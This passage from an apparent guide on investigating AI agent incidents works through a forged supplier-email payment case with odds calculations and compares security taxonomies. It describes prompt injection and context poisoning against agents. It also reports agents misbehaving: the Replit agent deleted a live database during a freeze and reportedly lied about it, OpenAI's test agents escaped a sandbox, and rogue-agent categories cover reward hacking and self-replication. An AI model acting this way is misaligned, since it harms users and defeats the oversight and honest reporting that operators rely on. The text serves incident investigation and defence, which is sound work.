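- Test results are what the operator finds afterwards. There are nine, including suspicious network traffic, a second sensor that is also wrong, and a sensor that works again after cleaning.

The researchers had no data on attacks, and the reports on technical failures were confidential, so they asked ten experts for probabilities. Eight yes-or-no factors have 256 combinations, far too many to ask about. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks*, explain the shortcut, which needs only one number per factor and one extra:

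P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀) × Π(1 − vᵢ)] × Π(1 − dⱼ)

Each v is the probability that one attack factor alone makes the cause an attack, and v₀ covers unlisted attack factors. Each d is the probability that one failure factor alone makes the cause a failure. The products (Π) include only the factors present.

With all five attack factors present, the experts' numbers give these results:

| Failure factors present | Probability of attack |
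|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Missing shielding | 0.38 |
| Poor maintenance | 0.24 |
| Poor maintenance and exposed location | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.02 |

A wrong reading is more suspicious when it comes from a well-maintained sensor than from a neglected one, which is more likely to fail on its own. However, an attacker who knew that investigators reasoned this way would choose a neglected sensor.

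Test results then update the probability. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of a failure:

new odds = old odds × P(result if attack) / P(result if failure)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose the only failure factor is poor maintenance, so the probability of attack is 0.24 and the odds are 0.24 / 0.76, or about 0.32. The operator then finds that the second sensor is wrong too. If that happens in 60 percent of attacks and 10 percent of failures (invented figures), the likelihood ratio is 6, and the odds rise to about 1.9, a probability of about 0.65.

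The researchers demonstrated the network on two made-up scenarios. It classified the problem as a failure when a badly maintained sensor worked again after cleaning. It classified the problem as an attack when a well-maintained sensor had an easy-to-reach cable and the second sensor was also wrong. The researchers could not test the network on a real floodgate, so nobody knows how often its answers would be right.

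### When the measurements cannot separate the two

More evidence of the same kind may not help. Roy and Dey (2023), in *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, work out when the behaviour of a physical system can reveal the cause at all. An attacker who controls a motor or valve can disturb the system only in the ways that device allows. A known type of fault also disturbs it in a characteristic way. Their measure compares the observed disturbance with both sets:

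M = distance to the nearest possible attack − distance to the nearest possible fault

A negative M means the disturbance is closer to an attack, and a positive M means it is closer to a fault. If M is zero, the measurements do not distinguish between the two.

In Roy and Dey's simulated system, an attack changes two quantities in the ratio 3 to 2, and a fault changes them in the ratio 2 to 5. A disturbance of (6, 4) fits an attack exactly, and one of (4, 10) fits a fault. But an attacker who could change the two quantities independently could also produce (4, 10). They call this a fault-mimicking attack.

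Someone who attacks an agent with text can usually imitate an innocent message, because a fraudster can write any email that a clerk could write. The company therefore needs evidence from outside the agent's context, such as the sender's domain.

The method also assumes that a fault and an attack never happen together. If both occur and their disturbances add up to (3, 2) + (2, 5) = (5, 7), M is about +1, so the method reports a fault and misses the attack.

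### Comparing the same value in several records

Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks*, use other kinds of record to study the software that manages solar panels, batteries and similar equipment on a power grid. Their method compares each measurement at the device in the field, in the network packet that carried it, and in the log of the program that received it. It also traces how the program used the value, to find changes made in the program's memory.

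Three of their five test cases show how the comparison works:

| What happened | Value at the device | Value in packet and log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | Fault |
| Attacker altered data in transit | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | Attack |
| Fault, and attacker altered data slightly | 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | Attack |

In the fault case, all three records agree, but the value is far outside its normal range. When an attacker alters the data in transit, the records disagree. In the last case, the fault caused the failure, but the attacker got the blame for changing the packet by about 4 percent. The researchers included this case to show how their method can go wrong. They worked with simulated events, and an analyst still has to choose the relevant records and draw the conclusion.

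The company can trace the account number in the same way, from the supplier's sent folder to its own inbox, the agent's context, the payment call and the bank's record. If the number is the same everywhere, it was already wrong for this invoice when someone wrote the email, and the company still doesn't know who wrote it.

### What carries over to agents

The structure of the floodgate model also works well for AI agents. An agent has contributory factors too, such as an inbox open to strangers or a long context that needs compaction. The tests described so far, from tracing to re-runs, replace cleaning the sensor.

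The probabilities for sensors do not carry over to AI agents. Someone can check a sensor's reading against a water-level scale, but whether an agent's action was correct depends on what its user authorised. Sensors of one type also wear out in similar ways for years, whereas a developer may replace an agent's model within months, and the old model's error rate does little to predict the new one's.

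Agents are easier to investigate in one respect, because an investigator can run them again. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the case offline in two versions. In the first, the software's tests used the live database, which the original report had given as the cause of the loss. In the second, they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs of the first version and in none of the 15 runs of the second. No attacker was involved in these runs, so an investigator of a similar deletion would know that the agent could well have done it without one. The experiment cannot prove what happened at Replit, because the researchers did not have the company's logs.

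The main difficulty is setting the starting odds that a harmful incident was an attack. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that the academic literature on AI agent security is large, but relatively few incidents from real use have been documented. The existing collections differ widely in the share of incidents that were attacks. Of the 72 incidents with real harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues examined, 10 involved an attacker, or 14 percent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 real-world attacks that caused harm and 87 harmful failures without an attacker, so attacks make up 51 percent.

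Part of the gap arises because the registry also covers cases in which an AI system was the target or a person acted on its output. Both collections depend on what people choose to disclose. Kumar and colleagues warn that their figures describe the collection and are not failure rates. The recorded causes can also be wrong. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

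A company may do better with its own history if it counts only payments that went to the wrong account after an email with new bank details. Most such emails are genuine and correct, and nobody investigates them.

### The payment in odds

Suppose the company expects one forged email in this group for every four careless but genuine ones. The prior odds of forgery are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. The numbers that follow are invented, but a real investigation would use real ones in the same way.

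The email's wording is ordinary. The company estimates that 60 percent of forged emails and 90 percent of genuine ones would read like this:

1/4 × 0.6/0.9 = 1/6

The odds fall to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14 percent. Ordinary wording is slight evidence that the email is genuine, because some fraudsters still write badly.

The company then finds that someone registered the sender's domain a few days before the email. It expects this in 30 percent of forgeries but only 0.3 percent of genuine emails:

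1/6 × 0.3/0.003 ≈ 17

The odds are now about 17 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. One fact from outside the agent has changed the conclusion, even though many forgeries would not have had a new domain.

If the company never kept the record of the sender, it cannot do the second step, and the probability stays at 14 percent. The missing record is evidence only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. A mail system that deletes every header after 30 days does so for both forged and genuine emails. If someone deleted this one email by hand an hour after the payment, the company should estimate how likely that would be under each explanation.

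The starting odds matter much more when the evidence is weak. The table repeats the calculation with the shares from the two incident collections:

| Starting odds | After the wording | After the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 62, from Wang, Alam and colleagues | 10% | 91% |
| 1 to 4, the company's estimate | 14% | 94% |
| 92 to 87, from Kumar and colleagues | 41% | 99% |

People who disagree about how common attacks are would still reach the same conclusion if they had the domain record. Without it, their conclusion would depend largely on how common they assume attacks are, and nobody knows the true rate well.

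An investigator can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent once the cause is known. If one tool reports that the account number came from an outside document, and another blocks the payment for the same reason, the second result adds almost nothing. Engineers often assume independence to keep the calculation manageable. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), which updates the probability that each of several sensors is under attack, assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent. That assumption would fail against an intruder who tampers with several at once. An investigator who suspects an overlap can group the related findings and estimate one ratio for the group.

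### Acting on a 14 percent chance

The company doesn't have to believe there was an attack to protect itself against one. Suppose containment would cost 5,000 euros. This covers blocking the sender, holding payments to other recently changed accounts and warning the supplier. If there is an attacker and the company does nothing, it expects to lose another 100,000 euros. Containment is worthwhile when

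P(attack) × 100,000 > 5,000

which means whenever the probability exceeds 5 percent. At 14 percent, doing nothing has an expected cost of about 14,000 euros. The company should contain the possible attack without calling it one.

This calculation assumes that containment prevents the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises to 10 percent, and the company should still act. If it would prevent only a third, the threshold is 15 percent, and the money might be better spent on something else.

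The threshold also shows which further checks are urgent. If the domain were old, the probability of forgery would fall from 14 to about 10 percent, still above the original threshold of 5 percent. Checking the domain's age is therefore no reason to delay containment, though it matters for the finding. Calling the supplier could change the decision, because a clerk's confirmation would probably bring the probability well below 5 percent.

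The company should also protect the telephone rule from compaction now, since this takes little effort. The case file should record this fix, and any block on the sender, as precautions, so that a later reader does not mistake them for findings that a malfunction or an attack caused the harm.

### When both causes were needed

To find a mixed cause, the company has to show that the harm needed both the attack and the malfunction. The re-runs help show that it needed the malfunction. The agent paid without telephoning in 14 of 40 runs as recorded and in one of 40 with the rule restored. If restoring the rule never causes such a payment, about 13 of those 14 payments depended on the rule being missing. This suggests a roughly 93 percent probability that the real payment did too, although the figure is uncertain with so few runs.

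The company can combine this with the probability that the email was forged:

| Finding | Without the domain record | With the domain record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alone | 1% | 7% |
| Mixed cause | 13% | 88% |
| Malfunction alone | 86% | 6% |

The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding. With the domain record included, a mixed cause is most likely, so the company needs both repairs.

Some cases look mixed but are not:

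- An attack was present but made no difference, as in the power-grid case in which an attacker altered the data slightly during a fault. The harm is then a malfunction.
- The attacker caused the malfunction. If hidden text in the email made the summary leave out the telephone rule, the loss of the rule was part of the attack.
- The agent worked as designed, but the design was weak. If nobody had ever told the agent to telephone, a forged email that succeeded would be an attack that exploited a missing safeguard.

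The last distinction matters because almost every successful attack exploits some weakness. If any weakness counted as a malfunction, nearly all attacks would be classed as mixed and the category would be useless. It is better to say that something malfunctioned only if it departed from how its owner had set it up, as the agent did when it lost a rule it had been given. This can still be hard to judge when nobody wrote down how the agent was supposed to behave.

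The existing models can't represent cases in which an attack and a failure both contributed. In one part of his thesis, Chockalingam asked whether a problem was due to an attack, a failure "or neither", but the floodgate network includes only the first two possibilities. It divides 100 percent of the probability between them even when both contributed.

### When "undetermined" is the right finding

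A company should record the cause as undetermined only when no practical test is left that could distinguish attack from malfunction. Some doubt always remains, so the company needs a standard for naming a cause. It can decide before seeing the results to name one only if its probability reaches 90 percent under every reasonable choice of starting odds. The 90 percent threshold is a judgment, and a case that could lead to an accusation against a named person would need a higher one.

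The payment case passes this test with the domain record, because the probability of forgery is at least 91 percent for all three sets of starting odds. Without the record it fails, because the probability that the email was genuine would be 90 percent with one set of odds and 59 percent with another. The company could then truthfully say that it leans towards believing the email was genuine, but it should not record that as established.

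*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the OpenClaw agent, uses a similar category when sorting an agent's actions by how far the user asked for them. An action can be directly instructed, interpreted from an ambiguous instruction, started by the agent itself, or indeterminate. According to the study, even a complete record of the inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation.

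An undetermined finding should state what the company tested, what was missing and what would change the conclusion. It should also keep what is known apart from what is not. For the payment, it might read:

> The agent paid 48,000 euros without the required telephone call. The loss of the telephone rule during compaction very probably contributed, but we could not determine whether an attacker also contributed. We tested the email's text, including hidden text, checked the account number at each step, and did 120 re-runs. The company did not keep the email's headers. The clerk who may have written the email has left the supplier and has not replied, and the receiving bank has not named the account's owner. We estimate a 10 to 41 percent probability that the email was forged, depending on the starting odds. A reply from the clerk, the name of the account's owner, or the same account number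 in an email from an unrelated supplier would change the finding.

This is much more useful than the single word "undetermined". It establishes that the agent needs a repair and identifies whom the next investigator should ask. It also separates evidence that may still arrive, such as the clerk's reply, from evidence that is permanently lost, such as the headers. The company should set a date to review the case, especially if a reporting deadline forced it to file early.

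### The danger of a convenient verdict

One objection to the "undetermined" category is that people will abuse it. An investigator can choose it to avoid a week of work. A company may prefer it to admitting that its agent malfunctioned and lost a customer's money, or that an attacker exploited its failure to secure its systems. A company that keeps poor logs will also reach this verdict more often, so it could benefit from not keeping records.

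These risks are real, but the cases would be just as uncertain without the category. If a company had 100 cases like the payment without the domain record and filed them all as malfunctions, about 14 would actually be attacks. Nobody could find those later, because they would have the same label as malfunctions backed by good evidence. A company forced to choose could also pick whichever cause is less embarrassing.

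It is better to make "undetermined" a harder verdict to reach. For each missing record, the company should say whether it could have kept it. If so, it should fix the gap, whatever caused the payment. Someone who isn't responsible for the agent should review the finding, and the company should track how many of its cases end up undetermined. If one team leaves half its cases undetermined and a similar team leaves a tenth, the first team probably has inadequate logs or isn't investigating thoroughly enough.

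An investigator can still pad the list with tests that had no chance of finding anything. For each test, the report should therefore state what result would have pointed to an attack and how likely that result was if an attack had occurred. By that measure, finding no injected instruction in the supplier's email would be very weak evidence against an attack.

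## Classifying the incident in security taxonomies

Once the company has a finding, it has to classify the payment in a way others will recognise. Security teams usually take the class from a published *taxonomy*, a set of categories with rules for what belongs in each. A shared taxonomy lets a company compare its incident with others, count how often each kind occurs and look up defences. Four of the best known come from OWASP, MITRE, NIST and Microsoft. All four cover attacks on agents, two cover malfunctions, and none has a class for an undetermined cause.

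### Why many taxonomies begin with an attacker

Attackers copy methods that work, so a catalogue of methods helps a company prepare for attacks it has not yet seen. If a fraudster gets an agent to pay a false invoice, others will probably try the same trick. Knowing the method also helps a company choose defences. For indirect prompt injection, Cisco lists filtering the agent's inputs and using another language model as a moderator.

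Engineers plan new systems in much the same way. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a software security non-profit, describes threat modelling as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective" and then choosing defences. Assuming an attacker makes sense at the design stage, because an attacker will look for a weak point that an accident might not hit for years. It works less well for classifying harm that has already happened, when nobody knows whether there was an attacker.

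### MITRE ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. It consists mainly of *tactics*, an attacker's aims at each stage, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. According to Vectra AI's *AI agent security*, the August 2026 release contains 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques, 37 mitigations and 68 case studies.

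MITRE (2026) has expanded the catalogue's coverage of agents, which it says create new opportunities for adversaries. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on 14 of the new techniques and sub-techniques. One of them, AI Agent Context Poisoning, covers adversaries who manipulate an agent's context to influence what it does. The technique doesn't apply when ordinary compaction drops a telephone rule from the context, because no adversary is involved.

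*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD notes that the taxonomy covers the security of AI agents and pairs each category of attack with defences and their limitations. A malfunction has no attacker, so an investigator would have no goals or knowledge to record.

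Both organisations deliberately left out malfunctions because they set out to describe attacks, and a catalogue of attacks would be less useful if it also contained accidents. This becomes a problem when a company uses either catalogue as its only list of incident types. Trend Micro, another security company, pointed out that accidental risk often comes from a weakness that matches neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability.

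### Microsoft's failure modes

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) classifies failures instead of attacks. It divides them into security and safety failures, and separates those new to agents from those that already existed. Security failures involve a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example when an attacker changes what the system is trying to do. Safety failures harm users or society in other ways.

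This leaves room for harm without an attacker, but the division is based on the kind of harm, not its cause. The two categories can also overlap. An agent that loses its telephone rule has harmed its user, which suggests a safety failure. It has also stopped working as its owner set it up, which someone could reasonably call a loss of integrity and therefore a security failure.

The first version of the taxonomy relied on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling and Microsoft's early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it in June after a year of red teaming, in which Microsoft's own staff attack its systems to find weaknesses. Red teaming works well for finding failures that an attacker can cause, but it is likely to miss failures that arise in normal use, such as an agent losing a rule in the fourth hour of routine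 work.

### The OWASP Top 10

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published on 9 December 2025, lists what OWASP (2025) considers the most critical security risks of autonomous AI systems. Each entry has a code from ASI01 to ASI10. More than 100 specialists contributed to the list.

The list mainly covers attacks, but some entries also cover harm without an attacker. The table follows the wording in LatticeFlow AI's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10*, which restates each entry as a risk with matching controls. The table includes Agent Goal Hijack for comparison.

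| Entry | Causes in the description | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Adversaries manipulate the agent's objectives, choice of task or decisions | Yes |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Prompt injection, misalignment, unsafe delegation or ambiguous instructions | No |
| ASI08, Cascading Failures | A hallucination, malicious input, a corrupted tool or poisoned memory | No |
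| ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Adversaries or misaligned agent designs | No |
| ASI10, Rogue Agents | Goal drift, workflow hijacking, reward hacking or self-replication | No |

The other five entries mostly concern weaknesses that someone exploits, such as leaked credentials, tampered software or forged messages between agents.

The list is deliberately short. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises it for covering only the ten most prominent risks, giving little detail on how attacks appear in practice, and being hard to turn into specific controls. LatticeFlow AI's version partly addresses the last criticism by including 41 controls.

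### Where Agent Goal Hijack ends and Rogue Agents begins

Published summaries differ on whether an agent must be compromised to count as rogue. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* defines rogue agents as "compromised or malicious". The security vendor Indusface, however, says that an active attacker is involved in Agent Goal Hijack but not in Rogue Agents.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), written by the list's leads for its launch, links ASI01 to hidden prompts that made assistants leak data. It links ASI10 to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the example of the Replit agent that deleted a live database. No attacker is known to have been involved in that case.

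A month later, Sotiropoulos (2026) explained both entries in slides for a talk, *Agentic Security*. He described ASI01 as the case where an agent "gets steered toward someone else's objectives" and ASI10 as the case where it "becomes misaligned or compromised and acts independently". He listed repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as possible causes of ASI10.

ASI10 covers an agent that drifts unprompted. The narrower definition appears on an overview slide in the same talk, where it is labeled a release candidate. Palo Alto Networks uses the same wording. Even in that definition, "malicious" probably describes the agent's behavior, not who caused it, because in LatticeFlow AI's version, agents become malicious or compromised through goal drift or reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating).

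Indusface is right that ASI01 needs an attacker, but ASI10 can involve one too. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that an ASI10 incident can begin with a prompt injection, a goal hijack or a tampered component, but that the entry concerns "the loss of behavioral integrity once divergence begins, not the initial intrusion itself". One incident can therefore belong to both entries if an attacker redirects an agent (ASI01) and the agent then acts outside its purpose (ASI10).

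Snyk's *Rogue agents* has a fictional example in which both could apply. An agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index. It reads a document, written like an internal memo, that argues for broader coverage and for ranking popular pages higher. Over time, Indexer starts following links outside its approved folders and pushing rarely opened security warnings out of the search results. Investigators find no exploit, no malicious code and no broken access rule.

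Snyk calls the memo poisoned, so the example is an attack that leads to rogue behaviour. But an overeager product team could have written the same words in good faith. ASI10 (Rogue Agents) would fit either way, but ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) would fit only if someone wrote the memo to manipulate the agent.

It is less clear how badly an agent must behave to count as rogue. OWASP's example is dramatic. Sotiropoulos's slide quotes Replit's chief executive as saying the agent "hid it and lied about it". An agent that pays one invoice without making a required phone call has done its job badly, but it hasn't hidden anything or adopted a goal of its own.

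Researchers have drawn this line in different places. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) summarises ASI10 as "rogue agent misalignment". Kumar and colleagues use a broad rule for their incident registry, which includes any agent that behaves harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope, as well as any agent that an adversary operates. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) requires an agent to operate persistently and undetected across an environment, and therefore rules ASI10 out for a single coding agent. OWASP's own Replit example would hardly meet that requirement.

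The cause of the Replit deletion is also uncertain. Sotiropoulos says the agent hallucinated a maintenance task, whereas the original report attributed the deletion to software tests that used the live database. If the tests were the main cause, the incident was closer to an ordinary configuration mistake than to an agent going rogue.

### The payment in each scheme

To compare the four taxonomies, suppose the company files the 48,000-euro payment three times: as a pure attack, as a malfunction in which a clerk wrote the email, and as undetermined.

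| Taxonomy | Attack | Malfunction | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 | ASI01 and ASI02 both fit | ASI02 fits, ASI10 is arguable | ASI02 fits, ASI01 and ASI10 remain possible |
| MITRE ATLAS | AI Agent Context Poisoning is the closest technique | No class | No class unless the company assumes an attacker |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, loosely | No class | No class unless the company assumes an attacker |
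| Microsoft | Security failure | Safety failure, arguably also security | Either is possible, with no class for an unknown cause |

Even the attack fits some classes only loosely. The forged email may contain a false account number but no instruction. The false number changes where the agent decides to send the money, which is enough for ASI01 as LatticeFlow AI and Kumar and colleagues word it, but the agent's goal is still to pay the supplier. If hidden text in the email also made the compaction summary leave out the telephone rule, the company could add ASI06, which covers attackers who corrupt an agent's memory or context.

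ASI02 is the only specific class that fits all three versions. In each one, the agent used a legitimate payment tool in a way that caused a loss, and the class covers both injected text and ambiguous instructions. The class fits the malfunction slightly less well, because the telephone rule was clear until compaction removed it.

A small change in the facts can put an incident in a different class. Sotiropoulos illustrates ASI09 with an assistant that reports a fraudulent supplier payment as safe because someone has poisoned its memory. A finance employee trusts the assistant and approves the payment. The loss would be much the same as in the company's case, but ASI09 requires a person to be misled, and nobody at the company approved the 48,000 euros.

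If an incident had mixed causes, the company could give it more than one OWASP code, but in ATLAS it could record only the fraudster's part. Someone who later searched ATLAS would learn about the forged email but not about the missing rule, which could still lead to harm the next time a clerk sent a careless message.

### When a tool chooses the code

Companies may leave the coding to software, which has to turn each definition into something it can check. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a rule for ASI01 that uses a graph of an agent's inputs, goals, reasoning and actions. The rule has three conditions:

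1. The agent's goal differs from the original request or has grown beyond it.
2. The change traces back to untrusted outside input, poisoned memory or an unauthenticated message from another agent.
3. The agent's later decisions and actions follow from the change.

These conditions are sensible for finding suspicious runs, but in the payment case they test where the text came from, not why someone wrote it. The second condition would treat a clerk's email and a fraudster's alike, because both are outside input. The first might exclude both, because paying the supplier was part of the original task.

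If the company never kept the email, the software cannot trace anything back to it and will not report ASI01, which someone could easily mistake for evidence of a malfunction. The software needs to distinguish a trace that leads to a trusted source from one that ends because the log is incomplete.

Human coders can also hide uncertainty unintentionally. Kumar and colleagues gave at least one OWASP code to each of the 451 records in their registry that fell within the list's scope. They allowed several codes per record and describe the result as an index of mechanisms, not a measure of risk. The index works well for searching, but readers cannot tell from the codes how many incidents had an attacker. For example, the class for rogue agents includes both agents that went wrong unprompted and agents that criminals operated.

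### The case for putting intent first

Many security specialists would still ask first whether there was an attacker, mainly because attackers react to defences. Replacing a worn-out sensor solves the problem, but a fraudster whose address the company blocks can write from another one.

Attacks also tend to affect more people than mistakes do. A careless clerk's email usually concerns one supplier and a few customers, while a fraudster may be sending the same forged email to hundreds of companies. If the company files the payment under a standard ATLAS technique, others can search for the same method and learn which defences to try. A general class such as "payment error" would not help them much.

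This is a strong argument for separate catalogues of attacks but a weaker one for sorting every agent incident by intent, because agents can also work around defences when no attacker is directing them. OpenAI's test agents did this before they broke into Hugging Face.

Putting intent first also makes the classification unstable. If the company has to classify the incident before it knows how new the sender's domain is, it will record a malfunction. Once the company sees the domain record, it will have to move the incident to the opposite half of the taxonomy, and anyone who has already counted it as a malfunction will have to correct the count.

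The class points to the right defence only if the company has judged the intent correctly. Otherwise, the company may look for a fraudster and leave the telephone rule unprotected, or protect the rule and not look for a fraudster. If the company doesn't decide what the intent was, a taxonomy that starts with intent can't point to any defence.

### The case for classifying by effect or failed control

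The company can instead classify the incident by what it can see. On the first day, it knows that an agent sent money to an unconfirmed account and that nobody phoned the supplier, but it may never know who wrote the email. A class based on the effect, such as "unauthorised payment", or on the control that failed, such as "confirmation missing", can therefore be correct from the start.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) classifies both goal hijacking by an adversary and deceptive misalignment, in which a model secretly pursues other aims, as threats to an agent's goals and state. They have different causes, but both affect what the agent is trying to achieve.

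Many defences also work regardless of the cause. LatticeFlow AI checks whether a person has to approve high-risk actions, and uses the same check under at least five OWASP entries: ASI01, ASI02, ASI05, ASI08 and ASI09. ATLAS has 37 mitigations for 178 techniques and sub-techniques, so much of the advice must cover more than one technique. In the payment example, a system that refused to pay a new account until someone confirmed it by telephone would have stopped both the fraudster and the clerk's mistake.

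Snyk gives an older example from outside AI, the 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital. A software deployment error activated old code, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. There was no attacker, and each trade was authorised. An automatic limit on losses could have stopped the trading early, whether a mistake or an intruder had started it.

Under this approach, evidence about the sender's domain would not change the payment's class, because the agent still made an unconfirmed payment. New evidence about the controls might change the class. If the company found that the telephone rule was in the context after all and the agent ignored it, "confirmation missing" would still be right, but a finer class such as "rule lost in compaction" would be wrong.

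The weakness is that incidents in the same class can need different responses. If the company classified the incident as "unauthorised payment", it would repair the confirmation step but could leave the fraudster with access to the supplier's mailbox. The fraudster could then use the mailbox to ask a human employee for a payment, which the repaired agent could not prevent.

It can also be hard to say which control failed. The company's telephone rule, a spending limit, a check by the bank that the account name matched, or better security at the supplier could each have prevented the loss. Each investigator may choose a control that someone else is responsible for. A company can reduce this problem by listing every control that should have prevented the payment and recording what happened to each.

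### The case for separate fields

Engineers who study reliable computing had a way to separate these questions long before AI agents existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, covers accidents and attacks in one scheme. It calls the cause of a problem a *fault*, the resulting incorrect system state an *error*, and the incorrect service users get a *failure*.

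The scheme describes a fault by eight attributes:

- whether it arose during development or in use
- whether it came from inside or outside the system
- whether people or natural events caused it
- whether it affected hardware or software
- whether anyone had a malicious objective
- whether anyone acted deliberately
- whether a non-malicious fault was accidental or due to incompetence
- whether it was permanent or temporary

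Malice is only one attribute among several. It is separate from deliberate action because an engineer can deliberately leave out a safety check to save time without wanting to cause harm.

This suits the payment well. The email was an external fault that a person caused while the agent was in use, whether its author was a fraudster or a clerk. The lost telephone rule was an internal fault. Avizienis and colleagues use the term *vulnerability* for an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm, so the scheme can represent a mixed cause without a special class. They also define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so an investigator can record a cause provisionally.

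The 2004 scheme doesn't have an "unknown" value for each attribute, but a company can easily add one. Trend Micro describes a newer scheme for AI risks that records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the harm was accidental or intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment. As Trend Micro describes it, the scheme lets an investigator mark who caused the harm and the timing as unknown, but it has no such option for intent, which the company needs for the payment.

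A simple record of the payment could look like this:

| Field | Before the domain evidence | After the domain evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 48,000 euros paid to an unconfirmed account | No change |
| Failed control | Telephone confirmation | No change |
| Source of the account number | An email from outside the company | No change |
| Fault in the agent | Rule lost in compaction, which very probably contributed | No change |
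| Intent of the email's author | Unknown, 10 to 41 percent probability of forgery | Malicious, at least 91 percent probable |
| Work that follows | Protect the rule and contain a possible attack | Also find the fraudster and warn other customers |

The new evidence changes one finding and creates more work, but the rest of the record remains correct. If a clerk had instead confirmed writing the email, the company would have changed the same field to "not malicious" and could have stopped looking for a fraudster.

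Separate fields also have disadvantages. A busy responder may not want to fill in a long form, and managers often want a single label for a chart. Even eight attributes with two values each have 256 possible combinations, although Avizienis and colleagues found only 31 of them likely. If every company chose its own fields, the results would be hard to compare.

The company could avoid most of this with a short form that records the effect, the controls that failed, the suspected causes and the intent, with a level of confidence for each. It can then derive the labels that other people expect. If it establishes that an attacker wrote the email and that the email redirected the agent's decision, it can add ASI01 and the closest ATLAS technique. Until then, it can use ASI02 and leave the ATLAS field empty, with a note that the author's intent is unknown.

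The form has to specify whose intent it means. In the payment case, it should mean the intent of the person who wrote the email. An agent may write a misleading report or conceal a mistake, as the Replit agent reportedly did, but this doesn't show that any person wanted the harm, so the deception belongs in the description of what the agent did. If "intentional" could refer to the agent or a person, one investigator would mark the Replit deletion as intentional because the agent lied, while another would mark it as accidental because nobody had ordered it.

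Recording the taxonomy's version and the date is also worthwhile, because it lets a later reader tell whether the label changed because of a new release or because of new evidence. ATLAS and Microsoft's taxonomy both changed in 2026, and a later release could include a technique that fits the forged email better than AI Agent Context Poisoning does. The company might then change the label without having learned anything new about the payment.

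## Recording and reporting an incident whose cause is unknown

A company can wait until its investigation ends to classify an incident under a threat taxonomy, but incident database entries and reports to regulators are usually due much earlier, when the first explanation may still be wrong. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in to its systems, it wrote that the event matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been expecting. Anyone who made a database entry before OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible would have recorded an unknown attacker.

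AI Investigations, a website of free resources for investigators, treats the class of an incident as a finding of the investigation. At the start, an investigator rarely knows whether the agent acted by itself, someone used it to do harm, or someone attacked it. Some definitions of an incident require knowing this first. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) defines an AI security incident as a compromise that happens through AI-specific attack methods, such as prompt injection or data poisoning. A company that used only this definition could not record an incident until it had found an attack.

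### Six schemes compared

Four schemes are useful for recording incidents: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, a causal taxonomy from MIT, and VERIS, a vocabulary that security teams have long used to describe breaches. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose reporting duties.

| Scheme | What qualifies an event | Where an unknown cause goes | How an entry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
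| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near-harm | Under potential causes | Editors attach new reports and revise the fields |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, or plausible harm for a "hazard" | No field for cause | New articles join the entry |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Nothing, since it only sorts | "Other" | Someone recodes it |
| VERIS | Damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, including by accident | "Unknown" | The organisation recodes its own record |
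| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | In an incomplete first report | The provider files a complete report later |
| SB 53 | Severe harm, or dangerous deception by a model | In a short free-text statement | The developer may file an amended report |

The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Editors can open an entry based on an allegation, before anyone has established what happened. The database classifies technical causes with a scheme called Goals, Methods and Failures. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) introduced the scheme and describes technical failures as "potential causal factors" in the behaviour people observed. Coders list known failures separately from potential ones.

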